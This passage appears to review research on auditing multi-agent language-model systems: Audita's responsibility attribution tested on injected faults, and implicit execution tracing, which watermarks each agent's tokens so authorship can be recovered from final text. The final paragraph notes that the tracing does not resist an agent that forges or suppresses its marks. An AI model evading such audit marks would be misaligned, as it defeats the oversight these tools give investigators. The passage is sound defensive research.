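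The main test with language models used a group of agents that solved school mathematics problems, with faults that Du and Chen had injected. It had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The error score is the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, so lower is better:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |
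| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| A language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |

In 95% to 98% of the bad outcomes, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, so a method that names only one culprit would be partly wrong about almost all of them. In a separate set of simulated robot accidents, Audita found no culprit in the 300 that had none, while language models named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

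The tests favoured Audita because the correct degrees came from the same theory of responsibility that it uses. The results show that it applies this theory well, but a court or an insurer might prefer a different one. The tests also used systems that Du and Chen could rerun. On 184 recorded runs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version named the labelled agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. The full method's advantage therefore depends on being able to rerun the incident.

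Computing time doubles with each additional candidate action, and Audita can handle about eight in one second. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour. This is acceptable for investigating one accident but too slow for reviewing every conflict.

Audita's most important limitation for parallel modules is its assumption that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although no agent was wrongly blamed. The canary agents exchanged no messages and affected each other only through the cluster, so Audita could connect them only if the software also recorded their reads and writes of the cluster as messages.

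### When only the text survives

Sometimes the logs are gone and an investigator has only the agent's answer, for instance as text pasted into an email. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which marks the text while the agents write it.

Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. An auditor who holds all the keys scores how well short stretches of text match each one. The auditor places a boundary wherever the best-matching key changes, then assigns each segment to the agent whose key matches it best. Using the keys didn't significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics.

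With four to six agents and undamaged text, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. The better of two existing watermarking schemes, with a separate key for each agent, did almost as well, scoring 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points lower.

Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish which agent caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs, used the marks to restore them, and asked a language model which agent was responsible. The model was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on how it read the transcript. Without the marks, it was right in at most 4.17% of cases. When marked transcripts kept their original names, it was right in 33.13% to 54.16%.

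Implicit execution tracing recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from the order in which parallel modules worked. It can't recover tool calls, values that modules read, or proposals that lost a conflict, unless they appear in the text. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the marks, so if one module summarises another's work, the summary may be traceable only to the module that wrote the summary. The method also requires every agent to have used its key from the start, and it isn't designed to withstand an agent that forges or suppresses marks.
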